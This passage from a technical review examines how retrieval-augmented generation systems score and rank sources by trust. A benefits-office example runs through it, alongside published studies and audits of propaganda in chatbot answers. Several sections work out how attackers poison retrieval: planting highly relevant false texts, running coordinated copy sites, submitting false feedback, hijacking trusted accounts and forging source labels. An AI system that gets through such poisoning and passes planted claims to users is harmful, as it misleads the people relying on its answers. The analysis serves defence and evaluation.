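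Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought the idea to RAG with a system called RA-RAG. It needs a set of test questions but not their correct answers. For each question, the language model answers from one source at a time, and a filter changes any answer that the source's documents don't support to "I don't know". The software groups answers that mean the same thing. It then estimates the trust scores as follows:

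1. Give every source a weight of v = 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and take the answer with the highest total as correct.
3. Set each source's trust score, w, to the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out its "I don't know" replies.
4. Set its new weight to v = N · w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

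The formula in step 4 gives no weight to a source that is right only one time in N, about as often as guessing among N answers would be.

Once the scores exist, the same weighted vote answers users' questions. Hwang and colleagues print a case with six sources and the question of when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Three sources don't know. Two, with estimated trust scores of 0.26 and 0.32, give November 2018, and one with 0.89 gives November 2017. An ordinary majority vote picks 2018. The weighted totals are

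November 2018: (6 × 0.26 − 1) + (6 × 0.32 − 1) = 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48

November 2017: 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34

so the system gives 2017, which is correct.

Querying every source for every question would take a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most trusted source, works down, and stops when four have returned an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the four most trusted sources were used whether or not they had anything relevant.

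Those sources were artificial, but the researchers also estimated trust scores for three real ones, two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, using Google News for comparison. They checked the results against fact-checkers' verdicts. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, and the true shares of correct statements were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The method judged individual statements least accurately for the news account, at 80% compared with 93% or more for the politicians, because few other sources had yet covered its posts. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised subjects. The benefits office would have this problem immediately, because hardly anyone except the ministry publishes housing supplement rates independently.

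### Feedback on past answers

A system in use can also learn from its own record. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, designed one for cases where separate organisations each keep control of their own documents. Every source starts with a trust score, R, of 10. After each answer, the software updates the score of every source whose document d was in the prompt:

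R ← R + f(d) if the answer was correct

R ← R − f(d) if the answer was wrong

Here f(d) measures how much the document influenced the answer. One way to compute it is to regenerate the answer from different subsets of the document's sentences and measure how much each sentence changes the result. If the documents don't support the answer, the model presumably relied on its own memory. In that case, the software leaves R unchanged and lowers a separate usefulness score, which affects how often the system consults the source.

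Lu and colleagues tested this with six sources of Wikipedia text, corrupting between 0% and 100% of the material in each. In one test, all six held the same documents, but with the correct answers replaced by random words to different extents. After 500 practice questions, trust scores raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 37.4% to 46.6%, compared with 49.0% when the documents were clean. In another test, each source held different documents, and accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 37.4%, because the system had learned to prefer the cleanest source, which often didn't have the document it needed. Sources in real organisations mostly hold different documents, so the smaller gain is a better estimate of what trust scores would achieve there.

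Another weakness of the update rule is that R grows with use. If f(d) is always 0.3, a source that contributed to 100 correct answers and 50 wrong ones would reach 25, while one with 20 correct answers and no wrong ones would reach only 16. The score therefore ranks a popular source that is wrong a third of the time above a rarely used source that has never been wrong. Dividing R by the number of answers the source contributed to would correct this.

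Feedback also has to come from somebody who knows the right answer. The experiments used questions with known answers, but a claimant who asks for the supplement rate doesn't know it and may well prefer £140 to £112. At the benefits office, corrections from caseworkers would be much more useful than thumbs-up ratings from the public.

### Trust passed along links

Staff can check only a small part of a large collection, but their verdict on one document is evidence about others. TrustRank, a 2004 method for demoting spam in web search, started from a few pages that people had checked and passed trust along their links, on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, September 2026) describes TrustPropRAG, a similar system for RAG. Its links record whether two documents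 share a source, support each other or contradict each other.

Every document i gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The software chooses all the scores together to minimise the sum of three kinds of penalty:

- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each pair that supports each other or shares a source
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each pair that contradicts each other
- λ(τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each document that somebody has rated, where yᵢ is close to 1 for "reliable" and close to 0 for "unreliable"

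The weight w represents the software's confidence in the link, and λ sets how much the ratings count. Suppose notice A and forum post B contradict each other, and a caseworker marks A as reliable. With w, λ and y all equal to 1, the penalties are zero when τ_A = 1 and τ_B = 0. One rating therefore determines the scores of both documents, and any copy of B would also get 0.

Last year's notice is harder. D shares a source with A but contradicts it on the rate. If the software records both links, it has to minimise

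(τ_A − 1)² + (τ_A − τ_D)² + (τ_A + τ_D − 1)²

The value is lowest at τ_A = 2/3 and τ_D = 1/2. The outdated notice, D, gets a middling score and lowers the score of the current notice, A, even though a caseworker has vouched for A. The method has no way to represent that each notice is correct for its own year.

Li and Chen tested 300 questions from each of three datasets, with 805 to 1,037 documents per dataset. Half the questions had fluent false documents written to contradict the true ones, and 30% of all documents had a rating. The share of true documents among the five in the prompt rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. The next table shows where the gain came from for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets.

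| Version | Correct answers | True documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 31% | 51% |
| Ratings used only for the rated documents | 36% | 62% |
| Ratings spread over support and contradiction links | 44% | 79% |
| The same, with shared-source links | 49% | 92% |

The last row is too favourable. These two datasets don't record sources, so Li and Chen invented sources and put true and false documents in separate groups. No invented source published both, so one rating reveals whether a whole group is true or false. The third row doesn't depend on this grouping and is still well above the second, so spreading the ratings does help.

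Building the links took between 10 and 18 minutes. Most of that work grows with the number of document pairs, and a collection 100 times as large would have about 10,000 times as many pairs. At that size, the slowest dataset would take about four months, unless the software compared only documents on similar subjects.

### Copies, newcomers, false feedback and takeovers

Each method fails in different circumstances.

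| Problem | Ratings by type or site | Agreement | Feedback | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that look independent | Each new site is unrated | They can outvote honest sources | Each copy builds its own record | They support each other, but one bad rating lowers them all |
| New source | No rating | No score until it answers test questions | Starts at a default score | Score depends on its neighbours |
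| False feedback | No effect | No effect | Changes the score directly | Spreads to linked documents |
| Trusted source taken over | Keeps its rating until somebody revises it | Keeps its score until the next estimate | Falls slowly as wrong answers accumulate | Forged documents gain trust from genuine ones |

Copies are the biggest problem for trust scores based on agreement. Suppose RA-RAG uses four test questions to estimate trust for a ministry, a charity and three websites that secretly have one owner. All five sources are right on two questions, but the three websites give the same false answer on each of the other two. In the first round every source has a weight of 1, so the false answers win by 3 to 2. The websites match the winning answer on all four questions and get w = 1, while the ministry and the charity match it on only two and get w = 0.5. Their weights become 5 × 1 − 1 =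 4 and 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the false answers win the second round by 12 to 3. The weights then stop changing, and each website's trust score w remains twice the ministry's.

Hwang and colleagues found RA-RAG robust with up to seven bad sources out of nine, but in their test each source made its errors independently. Sites with one owner make the same errors on purpose. The remedy is to count these sites as one source, which requires detecting common ownership or near-identical text. Matching the text is much harder if the operator has a language model reword every article.

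No default score for a new source is safe. A score of zero shuts out honest newcomers, as in Alwasiak and colleagues' system, while a score near the average lets a discredited source come back under another name. Lu and colleagues start every source at 10, so a source whose score has dropped to 4 would gain by registering again.

Lu and colleagues keep their scores on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter, and each source signs a digest of the question before anyone can update its score. This lets an auditor trace every change to a real question, but it doesn't establish that the feedback was honest. An attacker can ask real questions and approve false answers, and the fees would hardly deter anyone, since an update cost between 1.1 and 2.6 US cents in October 2025. TrustPropRAG still did better with feedback than without it when 40% of the ratings were wrong, but those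 errors were random. Li and Chen prove that a rating's influence shrinks with distance across the links, so an attacker would do best to falsify ratings of well-connected documents, though nobody has tested this.

Hwang and colleagues also warn about hacked accounts, because the attacker benefits from the account's good record. Cumulative scores adjust especially slowly. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, a source loses 0.25 points for each wrong answer it contributes to, so one that had risen from 10 to 60 would have to contribute to 200 wrong answers to fall back to 10. Giving recent answers more weight would reduce that number. A document should still go through the checks at ingestion, however high its source's score.

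### Propaganda sites in chatbot answers

The Pravda network, a coordinated propaganda operation run from Moscow, has published some 3.6 million articles across about 150 web domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. A method that counts each domain as an independent source would give the network about 150 votes. NewsGuard reported in early 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers and debunked them in about half.

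Later audits found very different rates. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin propaganda, even on subjects taken from it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news far more often. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, likewise found that chatbots mostly debunked propaganda claims, though AI summaries above search results did worse.

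At the other extreme, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. GDI (the Global Disinformation Index), which rates news sites, chose questions about "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. The 70% includes answers that repeated a claim while casting doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining difference from Greene and Shapiro. Greene and Shapiro's sample is far larger and closer to what people ask, so it gives a better estimate of the overall risk, while GDI's shows where the risk is concentrated.

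One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral answered yes in one attempt. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. In a data void, agreement between sources doesn't show that a claim is reliable, because the only sources that mention the subject agree with each other. The useful evidence is the absence of other reports, which a trust score attached to the retrieved documents doesn't capture.

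GDI also tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the result fits the distinction between sources and claims, because a claim can reach the model through a site that isn't on the list. The think tank Demos found a similar tactic in a study of 3,000 answers from five models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that propagandists place false material on sites that look credible so that chatbots will treat it as reliable evidence. About one answer in six supported the claims of an organisation under EU sanctions.

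Even a clear official list has no effect unless somebody applies it. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. But when Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots, most still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

### Who should set the ratings

Professional raters have the advantage of publishing their criteria, so a site can find out why it scored badly and correct its practices. Lin and colleagues also found that six groups with different methods ranked sites similarly, which would be unlikely if each group were only expressing its own taste.

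Critics reply that the raters may share biases, particularly toward large, established publishers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings removes only biases specific to individual raters. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, the outlets that dominated Google's results had higher median ratings than other outlets, at 0.78 against 0.70 in Britain and 0.83 against 0.71 in the United States. Critics also allege political bias. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports that sites with more right-leaning audiences tended to have lower quality scores (a correlation of −0.35).

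Neither figure shows whether the raters are biased. Large publishers can afford editors and fact-checkers, so they may be more accurate, and the political correlation could reflect what the sites publish as easily as who rates them. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of claims from each group of sites without knowing where they came from. The critics have a stronger case about missing ratings, because a system that treats an unrated site as worthless favours established publishers whether or not the raters are biased.

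Hwang and colleagues object that reputation doesn't necessarily match accuracy, so they would measure accuracy instead, using agreement between sources. This avoids relying on a rating company's judgement, but it favours the majority. A small local paper that alone reports a true story looks wrong until others confirm it, and large outlets that reprint one agency's report appear to confirm it independently. User ratings favour whichever side organises more people to submit them.

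The benefits office can score its main sources without an outside rater because it knows that the ministry sets the rates. It can write a short table of scores by type of source and subject, with a named person responsible for it. The ministry would score high on rates but have no score on the opening hours of local offices, which the council knows better. An assistant that searches the whole web has to use outside ratings or agreement for most sites. Its operator should publish which ratings and cut-offs it uses, keep "unrated" separate from "unreliable", and give publishers a way to appeal.

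## Combining relevance and trust in one ranking

After the access filter has removed the claimant's file, the benefits office still has to choose which chunks go into the prompt. Each remaining chunk has a relevance score, r, and a trust score, t, which a ranking rule combines. Published rules that look similar can rank the same two documents in opposite orders.

In this example, a claimant asks about the housing supplement in everyday words that match the forum post, B, almost exactly. B gets a relevance score of 0.98. The ministry's notice, A, states the correct rate in official language and gets only 0.60. The office gives A a trust score of 0.95 and B 0.40.

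### Three rules, one example

The simplest rule multiplies the scores:

score = r × t

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses this product with a fixed trust score for each type of source. The scores range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

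Another rule adds the scores, with a weight w on relevance:

score = w · r + (1 − w) · t

*RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) sets w to 0.6. It ranks snippets from web searches as evidence for deciding whether a sentence makes a checkable claim.

A threshold rule discards every document whose trust score is below a cut-off and ranks the rest by relevance alone. Alwasiak and colleagues built such a system for DRAGUN, a task on judging news articles in the 2025 edition of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Their system finds 1,000 passages by keyword, reorders them with a model that assesses relevance more closely, and examines the top 100. It keeps the first three that a language model rates as relevant and that come from a website with a trust score of at least 0.7.

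| Rule | B, forum post | A, ministry notice | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 | A |
| Sum, w = 0.6 | 0.588 + 0.160 = 0.748 | 0.360 + 0.380 = 0.740 | B |
| Threshold, 0.7 | Removed | 0.60 | A |

The weighted sum puts the wrong rate first by a small margin. If the office had given forum posts a trust score of 0.2, B's total would fall to 0.668 and A would rank first. The two documents tie when B's trust score is 0.38. Nobody can justify a hand-set score to that precision, so an office that uses the sum should check whether small changes in its trust scores alter the order.

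Ranking A first also doesn't keep B from reaching the model. If the prompt has room for five chunks and the collection holds few others on the subject, B is included under both the product and the sum, and only the threshold would exclude it.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker can't easily change A, but can write a text that matches the question closely. Zou and colleagues did so by copying the question into the text, so a relevance score like B's 0.98 is cheap to obtain. Under the product, the attacker's text outranks A when

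r_B / r_A > t_A / t_B

If the ranking multiplies relevance by trust, a forum post with a trust score of 0.40 must be more than 2.375 times as relevant as a notice with a trust score of 0.95 to outrank it. Relevance is measured by cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, so no such post can outrank a notice whose relevance is above 0.42.

Under the sum, the attacker needs a fixed lead instead of a fixed ratio:

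r_B − r_A > ((1 − w) / w) · (t_A − t_B)

With w = 0.6, A's lead is equivalent to 0.367 in relevance. A's relevance is 0.60, so the text needs a relevance of 0.967, or 1.61 times A's, to match its score. The text cannot match only those notices with a relevance above 0.63, because it would need a relevance above the maximum of 1.

These figures change if the attacker gets a page onto a better source, such as a council website with a trust score of 0.80.

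| Rule | Attacker's source has trust 0.40 | Attacker's source has trust 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 2.38 times A's relevance | 1.19 times A's relevance |
| Sum, w = 0.6 | A's relevance plus 0.37 | A's relevance plus 0.10 |
| Threshold, 0.7 | Impossible | Anything above A's relevance |

The threshold is the most effective rule against sources below the cut-off, because it excludes them, but the least effective against sources above it, because it ignores differences in trust among them. Applying a threshold first and then ranking the remaining documents by the product of relevance and trust would combine the advantages of both rules.

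### Putting the scores on one scale

These calculations assume that both scores run from 0 to 1 and use the range in a similar way, but many scores don't. Keyword search produces scores with no upper limit, and a score of 14 would outweigh any trust score added to it. Some rerankers produce negative scores, which reverse the effect of multiplying by trust. If two texts both have a relevance score of −2, the one with a trust score of 0.95 gets −1.90 and the one with 0.40 gets −0.80, so the less trusted text ranks higher.

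Cosine scores can distort the ranking even though they never exceed 1. If an embedding model gives every candidate a cosine between 0.7 and 0.9, relevance can change the weighted sum by at most 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2). The trust gap between a notice and a forum post changes it by 0.22 (0.4 × 0.55), so trust decides their order although relevance has the larger weight.

Normalisation puts scores on a common scale. A popular method, min–max normalisation, sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

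x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Lu and colleagues apply min-max scaling to their trust scores, which start at 10 and can grow without limit. Scores of 60, 12 and 10 become 1, 0.04 and 0. But scores of 10.2, 10.1 and 10.0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, although the system has hardly any evidence to tell those sources apart. When every source still has its starting score, the formula divides by zero, so the software needs a special case.

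Min–max normalisation of relevance scores lets an attacker lower the scores of other documents. If the candidates are A at 0.60 and two others at 0.50 and 0.40, A's normalised relevance is 1. Once B, the forum post, arrives with 0.98, A's drops to 0.34. The product of relevance and trust is then 0.40 for B and 0.33 for A, so B ranks first under the same rule that previously ranked it lower. The office can avoid this by fixing the minimum and maximum in advance, from a sample of ordinary questions.

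When a system knows only the order of its search results, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) suggests giving the result in position i a weight proportional to γ^(i−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With five results and γ = 0.5, the top result gets 52% of the total weight. With γ = 0.9 it gets 24%, which keeps more information from the lower results. These weights make sense only if the order reflects reliability, as a web search engine's order may to some extent. If the order comes from similarity alone, the largest weight goes to B.

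### Fetching more candidates than the prompt needs

Reranking by trust can only move up a document that the search has already fetched. If the office fetches five chunks for the five places in the prompt, reranking can change their order but can't bring in a notice that came sixth. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon therefore fetch 3k candidates for a prompt of k chunks, or 15 for a prompt of five.

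A larger pool also forces an attacker to plant more texts. If every planted text is more relevant than the genuine notice, 15 planted texts fill a pool of 15 and leave nothing trustworthy to promote. Anyone with a language model can easily produce 15 texts, so the pool of 100 passages that Alwasiak and colleagues examine is safer. Li and Chen combine the scores for every document in the collection, which removes the problem but is practical mainly for small collections like theirs, which has about 1,000 documents.

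The office can also work out when it has fetched enough. The search returns candidates in order of relevance, so no unfetched document is more relevant than the last one fetched. If r_m is the relevance of that last candidate and t_max is the highest trust score in use, an unfetched document can score at most

r_m × t_max under the product

w · r_m + (1 − w) · t_max under the sum

If r_m = 0.50 and t_max = 0.95, the limit under the product is 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. Once five candidates score above 0.475, a longer search can't change the top five. With a threshold, the search can stop once it has found k documents above it.

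### A test on health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the product on 120 health documents. They wrote ten of these to contain false or misleading medical claims and labelled them, correctly, as AI-generated or user-generated. They asked ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and cancer screening, and retrieved five documents for each question.

Precision at 5, the share of the five retrieved documents that were relevant to the question, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that were misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 results across all ten questions. The number of misleading documents fell by one for four questions, rose by one for two, and didn't change for the other four. Every question's results still included at least one misleading document.

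The gain in precision is therefore weak evidence of protection. Relevant documents took 12 more places than before, and removing two misleading documents can't account for that. Most of the gain must have come from replacing harmless, off-topic documents. The researchers defined relevance without regard to the source, so it isn't obvious why a trust score would raise precision. Perhaps the trusted documents in this small collection covered the test questions better.

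The two questions that got worse show a weakness of fixed trust scores. When relevance is multiplied by trust, a document can enter the top five only by overtaking one with a lower trust score. The misleading documents had scores of 0.40 or 0.30, so each one that entered must have been a user-generated text that displaced something rated lower, such as a harmless AI-generated page. Rating AI-generated text below user-generated text was a guess about health sources in general, and it helped the attacker on these two questions.

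A threshold of 0.5 would have removed all ten misleading documents, because their labels were correct. It would also have removed every harmless document of the same types.

The researchers also varied the gap between the highest and lowest trust scores, using four of the questions. A gap of 0.25 raised precision from 0.50 to 0.55, while gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. With so few questions, these results suggest only that a narrow range of trust scores has little effect.

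### When the label is wrong

All of these rules work best when the labels are correct. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also gave misleading documents the labels of more reliable sources, and report that the ranking then suppressed these documents less well. They give no rates for this comparison in their text and list a proper test of false labels as future work.

Falsely labelling an AI-generated page as a government page raises its trust score from 0.30 to 0.90, which triples its combined score. If B carried a government label, it would score 0.882 and outrank A, which scores 0.570. Under a trust threshold that excludes pages at 0.30 but admits them at 0.90, the false label would make an otherwise impossible attack easy.

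Labels based on a web address are easy to get. RAVE puts addresses ending in .org in a class for non-profit organisations, although anyone can register one. It describes its class for established news outlets with words such as "news", "times" and "post", which an attacker could put in the name of a new site. For a source like the ministry, the office should assign the label only after verifying the signature, and should store the label where the document's author can't edit it.

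### Provenance, consistency and relevance in one sum

*TriShieldRAG*, a defence with checks at three stages, uses a sum with three terms at retrieval:

trust = 0.45 · p + 0.35 · c + 0.20 · r

The provenance score, p, is 1.0 for curated sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for sources marked as poisoned. The consistency score, c, measures how many of a document's words also occur in the other retrieved documents. The system drops any document whose total is below 0.35 and sorts the rest by total. Relevance has the smallest weight because an attacker controls that score most directly.

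A correctly labelled document from a curated source always passes, because it scores 0.45 even with c = 0 and r = 0. But the formula doesn't guarantee that bad documents fail. A document with no provenance can score 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, well above the cut-off. A document from an unknown source starts at 0.225 and passes with a relevance of 0.625, even if nothing else agrees with it. The forum post would score at least 0.421.

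Changing the cut-off alone can't solve this. To let through every curated document, the cut-off θ must be no higher than the provenance weight, w_p. To block every document with zero provenance, it must be higher than the other two weights together:

w_p ≥ θ > 1 − w_p

Both conditions can hold only if w_p is more than 0.5. For example, if w_p is 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.5, a curated document scores at least 0.6 and a document with zero provenance scores at most 0.4. A separate rule that rejects documents with zero provenance would have the same effect and be easier to check.

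The score can also put the documents that pass in the wrong order. If several planted texts repeat one false claim, each with p = 0.5, c = 0.9 and r = 0.95, each scores 0.73. A lone ministry notice with p = 1, c = 0.2 and r = 0.6 scores 0.64 and ranks below all of them. If the planted texts were already marked as poisoned, their p would be 0.1 and their score 0.55, so the notice would rank above them. In the experiments the planted texts did carry such a mark, which the *TriShieldRAG* paper concedes is unrealistic.

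The consistency term helps only while genuine text dominates the retrieved set. The researchers expected it to favour planted documents once they made up more than half of the set, but measured the turning point at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Two planted texts among five retrieved documents (40%) are therefore enough to pass the turning point on the first two datasets. When four of the five were planted, a planted text had the highest trust score for 32% of questions on Natural Questions and 63% on HotpotQA, despite the mark against it. The whole defence also failed against an adaptive attacker.

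### Useful documents that rank too low

A stricter rule also loses correct answers, mostly on subjects that trusted sources don't cover. Suppose a forum post is the only document that mentions the closure of a local benefits office. For a question about opening hours, the post has a relevance of 0.40 and an unrelated ministry notice has 0.10. The product ranks the post first, by 0.160 to 0.095. The weighted sum ranks the notice first, by 0.440 to 0.400, because it adds to the score for trust even when a document is barely relevant. The threshold removes the post altogether.

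In the test where each source held different documents, Lu and colleagues lowered the weight on trust from 0.5 to 0.2 so that irrelevant text from trusted sources would stay out of the prompt.

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured the drawbacks of a much stricter restriction. Before a referendum on resuming accession talks, they evaluated a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. They put the same 287 questions to a system restricted to about 670 vetted articles and to one that searched the open web. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs judged the answers.

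| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one source flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The rates of flagged sources aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a vetted article only for being out of date and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The evidence for a difference in coverage is stronger. Of the 179 questions that reviewers judged in both versions, the web system alone answered 82 and the vetted system alone answered 8. Most of the vetted system's failures were responses stating that it didn't have enough information, which are much better than wrong answers. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a threshold should reduce coverage less in an up-to-date collection.

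For the web system, the researchers also tried listing trusted sites in the model's instructions, a softer preference that the ranking software didn't enforce. This had a limited effect, raising the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

The DRAGUN system's results don't show how much its trust threshold harmed its reports. The reports gave little support for the points that human assessors wanted covered, with an average score of 0.08 and a score of zero for nine of the 30 articles. Alwasiak and colleagues attribute this to evidence that only partly addressed the articles' claims, but they submitted no version without the threshold for comparison. They found that reordering by relevance alone also raised the average trust score of the sources, so relevance and trust can favor the same sources when nobody is planting text.

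Any threshold needs a rule for questions on which too few documents pass. If the software fills the empty places with untrusted documents, an attacker can target subjects that no trusted source covers. If it leaves them empty, it leaves out the post about the closed office. The benefits office could decide by subject. For payment rates it should leave the places empty, since the ministry always publishes the rates and a wrong figure costs claimants money. For opening hours it can admit the forum post, with its low trust score attached.

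### Choosing the weight

The published weights for the sum differ widely, and the choice determines which document wins in the example.

| System | Weight on relevance | Weight on trust | Ranked first in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVE | 0.6 | 0.4 | B, 0.748 to 0.740 |
| Li and Chen | 0.4 | 0.6 | A, 0.810 to 0.632 |
| Lu and colleagues, sources with the same documents | 0.5 | 0.5 | A, 0.775 to 0.690 |
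| Lu and colleagues, sources with different documents | 0.8 | 0.2 | B, 0.864 to 0.670 |

A and B tie when the weight on relevance is about 0.59. The weights aren't strictly comparable because each system scales its scores differently, but they also reflect what each team tested.

Li and Zubiaga chose the weight of 0.6 by trying values from 0.3 to 0.8 on one set of tweets about COVID-19, then used it for everything else. The evidence that their ranking helps is weak. On the test tweets, RAVE had an F1 score of 0.857, the same as a version that took the search engine's top results. On political speeches it scored 0.695, compared with 0.693 for snippets chosen at random. The task also doesn't involve answering questions, so there is no good reason to reuse the 0.6 in a RAG system.

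Li and Chen tuned their trust weight on questions with planted contradictions. The share of correct answers was highest at a weight of 0.6, stayed about the same between 0.5 and 0.8, and fell slightly above 0.8. But half of their questions had planted documents, far more than most collections would contain, and that favours a high trust weight.

Lu and colleagues found a sharper decline at the highest trust weight. With a small Llama model and sources that all held the same documents, accuracy was 30.6% without trust scores and improved as the trust weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5. At a weight of 1.0, which ignores relevance in the final ordering, accuracy fell to about 34%.

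An office that tunes its own weight between relevance and trust needs two kinds of test questions. In the first, a trusted document has the answer and a planted text contradicts it. In the second, only a low-rated source has the answer. If the test contains only ordinary questions with no planted text, tuning will favour relevance, because the test has no planted texts for the trust scores to push down the ranking. The office should check the results for each kind separately, since an average would hide a weight that does well on one and badly on the other.

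### Conditions that a high score can't offset

No choice of weight can reliably rank A above last year's notice, D, because the two have the same source and almost the same text. If D's relevance is 0.61, its product is 0.580 against A's 0.570, and the sum and the threshold also rank D first. The office needs to use the dates stored with each chunk to remove D before ranking.

Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, describe a search system at the Chinese company Baidu that works this way. It gives each document a 0 or a 1 for its source, its date and its facts, and takes the lowest of the three:

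pass = min(source, time, facts)

Documents that score 1 keep their existing order, which reflects how much they contribute to an answer. A good source can't make up for an expired date. In one case, an article published in August 2026 named the skier Eileen Gu as a coffee chain's new ambassador. The system dated the news to 2021 and ranked an older article that was still correct above it.

The source check passes government and company sites automatically, but passes an individual publisher only if it has a sound record in the subject of the question. When this check replaced fixed grades for types of website, the share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation rose by 5.2 percentage points, and human judges preferred the new answers slightly more often than the old ones. The fixed grades had apparently been excluding good specialists. In a separate comparison, dating documents by their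 content instead of their publication date added 4.1 points. None of these tests involved an attacker.

The check on facts is riskier for the benefits office. It rejects a document unless outside evidence confirms every claim that matters to the answer. It would reject the first notice of a mid-year increase to £118, because nothing else would confirm the increase yet.

Authorisation needs the same treatment as an expired date, but with no exceptions. Suppose the office instead made it a third term, a, equal to 1 for a permitted document and 0 for a forbidden one:

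score = 0.4 · r + 0.3 · t + 0.3 · a

A member of the public asks what income the claimant in document C declared. C's relevance (r) and trust (t) scores are both 0.95, so its combined score is 0.665 even with a = 0. A public guide to declaring income, with r = 0.45 and t = 0.90, scores 0.750, and a council page with r = 0.30 and t = 0.80 scores 0.660. C therefore ranks second and is included in the prompt.

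A larger weight on permission would not make this safe. A ranking fills k places with the best candidates it has, so if the pool has only four permitted chunks and the prompt has room for five, C takes the last place whatever the weight. Multiplying by a has the same flaw unless the software also discards every score of zero. Even then, a later adjustment could raise the zero. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, for instance, raise any adjusted trust score below 0.10 to 0.10, and a permission score treated the same way would no longer exclude anything.

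Tuning the weights to maximise correct answers would make matters worse, because C contains the correct answer and tuning would therefore reduce the weight on permission. The access filter has to run before the software ranks the candidates, and also before it normalises their scores, because a forbidden document included in the normalisation could still change the order of the permitted ones.

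## Applying policy while the answer is written

Suppose the access filter has removed the claimant's file, C, and the ranking has put the ministry's notice, A, above the forum post, B. The collection holds little else on the subject, so both chunks reach the model, one giving £112 and the other £140. The benefits office can still influence how much weight the model gives each chunk, whether it treats the text as evidence or as commands, what the answer may repeat and which sources it must cite. Developers can write each policy as an instruction in the prompt or enforce it in code around the model. Code can prevent some kinds of wrong behaviour that an instruction only makes less likely.

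### Trust labels in the prompt

The simplest measure is to put each chunk's trust score next to its text in the prompt. Li and Chen do this with the scores from their document graph, and instruct the model to rely more on documents with higher scores. Researchers have worked on this idea since 2024 under the name credibility-aware generation. *CrAM*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues, instead modifies the model's attention, the weights that control how strongly each part of the prompt affects the next word, so that a document with a low score has less influence. An office that rents a model over the internet usually can't change the model's attention, so it has to rely on scores in the prompt.

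Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that labels can help considerably. They attacked GraphRAG, which, like LightRAG, uses a knowledge graph, by planting text with a false relation that several questions depend on, such as which technique a piece of malware uses. As a defence, they added a sentence to every text in the collection rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. On one dataset, MuSiQue, this cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. Of the other defences they tried, rewording the question lowered the rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8.

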